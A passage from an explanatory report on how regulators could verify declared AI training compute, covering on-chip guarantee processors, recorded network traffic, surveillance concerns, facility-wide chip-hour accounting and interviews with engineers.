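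Several chips may use the same intermediate result, which the system must count only once when adding up receipts. Petrie and colleagues also mention that a developer could hide earlier computation by labelling its output as training data. Synthetic data raises the same problem for the EU threshold, so the receipts would have to cover the chips that generated it. The receipts they describe record total FLOP, and checking a declared format would require a separate total for each format.

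The verifier has to trust the enclosure, the processor's design and the factory that made the chip. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design so that anyone can inspect it. Petrie and Aarne think verification alone requires only that tampering with many devices leave visible evidence, while systems that restrict future use also need to disable the chip.

They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin serious work. Even if manufacturers had started when the proposal came out in April 2025, the changeover would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033, well after the proposal's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027.

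Retrofitting would be faster. One option is to replace the network card, which already handles data moving between servers, with a version that also acts as the guarantee processor. Changing the firmware of existing chips would be faster still, but the manufacturer would have to sign the new firmware, and its security would depend on whatever protection the chip already has. On some devices, an attacker can get past the signature check with a precisely timed change in voltage.

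No one knows what a finished system would cost. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept a system costing 1% to 2% of the data centre's cost in typical cases, 5% if needed to meet regulations, and 20% with strong high-level support. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100 million to $200 million, $500 million or $2 billion.

### Recording network traffic

Baker and colleagues, the RAND researchers, also consider monitoring devices that sit outside the AI chips. A device that records network traffic could be added to an existing data centre and wouldn't need to trust the GPUs. The traffic would then serve as evidence for later re-execution:

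1. **Copy.** A passive optical splitter in the network cable sends a copy of the light signal to a recording device.
2. **Commit.** The device computes hashes of the traffic. Only the hashes leave the building, while the operator keeps the traffic itself or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks random periods. The operator loads the corresponding traffic into an isolated machine on the site, which checks it against the hashes.
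4. **Re-run.** The machine repeats the declared work, compares the results with the recorded traffic, and reports only whether they match.

The traffic alone wouldn't reveal the training format. Chips generally pass on the results of FP4 and FP8 multiplications in BF16 or FP32, so the numbers on the cable can look the same whichever format was used. But the operator can't change those numbers once it has committed to the hashes. The verifier can therefore re-run a single step in the declared format and compare the result with what the chips sent, instead of relying on checkpoints the developer wrote.

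Storing the traffic could be a problem. One copy of the gradients for a model with 405 billion parameters takes 810 GB in BF16, which adds up to 81 petabytes over 100,000 steps. Real traffic would take more space because it includes many copies and intermediate results. Exactly reproducible training would avoid most of this storage, because the operator could regenerate the traffic for the chosen periods.

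Each side can attach its own recording device and compare the hashes, so the two don't need to agree on a trusted chip. Both still have to inspect the splitters and use cameras, seals or guards to make sure that no cable bypasses them. Work that stays inside a single server never crosses the monitored cables, but a frontier training run is far too large to fit in one. Splitters are sold commercially, but the complete system is still only a design, and its cost hasn't been measured.

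### Could the same hardware be used for surveillance?

A government could use a chip that can prove what it has computed to learn about its owner's work, and if the chip also enforces rules, someone else might be able to switch it off. O'Gara and colleagues compare these fears to the reaction to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to private calls. Objections over privacy and security flaws kept it from being widely adopted. A central monitoring agency would also be an attractive target for spies.

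The mechanisms would apply only to large systems of high-performance AI chips, which are a tiny fraction of all chips. The chips would release only specified facts, with the owner's knowledge and consent, and the designs would be open to inspection. Changes to the rules could require approval from several countries.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computation has significant potential for abuse. They argue that a version limited to verification would give governments no new coercive power, and that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. They say their proposal makes sense only if AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology.

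This reply is more convincing for signed readings than for enforceable rules, because checking a compute declaration takes a signed total, not a way to shut down the chip. But Petrie and colleagues also describe versions that stop working unless the owner installs an approved update every few months, which gives real power to whoever approves the updates. The original idea was to block any future update that made chips report to the authorities, but they now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. An owner would have to trust the approval process or insist on a chip that doesn't accept forced updates.

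### Accounting for a whole facility

Baker and colleagues call their check for undeclared training "compute accounting". It compares the declared work with the facility's total. If the operator can account for nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a large hidden run.

Suppose a facility has 100,000 H100s and a verifier examines a period of 30 days. The chips were available for 72 million chip-hours, and the declared workloads cover 92% of them. The remaining 8% is 5.76 million chip-hours, the same as in the earlier example of 8,000 H100s running for 30 days. The table gives the largest run that fits into this gap:

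| Format and utilisation of a hidden run | Rate per chip (TFLOP/s) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 40% | 396 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| BF16 at 60% | 593 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| FP8 at 40% | 792 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| FP8 at 60% | 1,187 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

At 40% utilisation, the gap is too small to contain a BF16 run above the EU threshold but large enough to contain an FP8 one. To rule out such a run in either format at up to 60% utilisation, the verifier would need explanations for about 97% of the chip-hours.

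The amount of unexplained compute also grows with time. If 8% of the chip-hours remain unexplained for a year, they could be enough for a BF16 run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or an FP8 run twice that size. To rule out a hidden FP8 run of 10^25 FLOP over the whole year, a verifier would need to account for about 99.7% of the chip-hours.

Honest operators would find that difficult, because chips break down, wait for jobs or undergo maintenance. The verifier therefore needs evidence that unexplained chips were idle. A guarantee processor could sign a statement that they were. A power meter on each server could provide the evidence today, since telling an idle chip from a busy one is much easier than estimating how many operations a busy chip performed. In the A100 measurements described earlier, a chip with no declared work drew less than 100 watts, compared with about 370 watts under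 load.

An operator can also hide chip time within the declared 92% by misreporting the number format. Suppose it declares all of that work as BF16 but runs it in FP8 at 1.25 times the speed. The work then takes only 73.6% of the chip-hours, which leaves 26.4% for undeclared training instead of 8%. That is enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilisation. The verifier therefore has to check that each declared workload needed the time declared for it, for example by timing a re-run on the same kind of chip.

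The accounts should be in chip-hours or measured operations, not theoretical capacity. If H100s trained in BF16 at 40% utilisation and the verifier compared the declared FLOP with the chips' FP8 capacity, 80% of that capacity would look unexplained even though every chip-hour was accounted for.

None of this covers chips the verifier doesn't know about. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters from public announcements, reporting requirements and chip sales, and using satellite images or energy data to look for undeclared sites. Even a rough map would help the verifier decide which facilities the accounts should include.

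### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Employees may know about a second data centre or a second set of records. Erben and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers at both developers and cloud providers, with anonymous reporting channels and safeguards against retaliation. The AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to violations of its rules, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether this is enough for reporting on training compute. Baker and colleagues also list whistleblower programmes as a verification method.

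It would be difficult for a developer to hide a falsely declared training format from its engineers, because someone has to decide which layers stay in BF16, adjust the scaling and deal with the run if it diverges. A false token count may be easier to hide, because many engineers who work on a model never need to know the final total.

A verifier could test the documents by interviewing several engineers separately, without waiting for someone to come forward. It could ask which layers ran in FP8, when the format changed and how long a failure interrupted the run, then compare the answers with the logs. Engineers forget details, so a contradiction wouldn't prove that the declaration was false, and their answers might match the logs only because the company prepared them. But if an engineer remembers a switch from FP8 to BF16 that doesn't appear in the logs, the verifier could ask for the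 checkpoints from just before and after the switch and re-run the steps between them.
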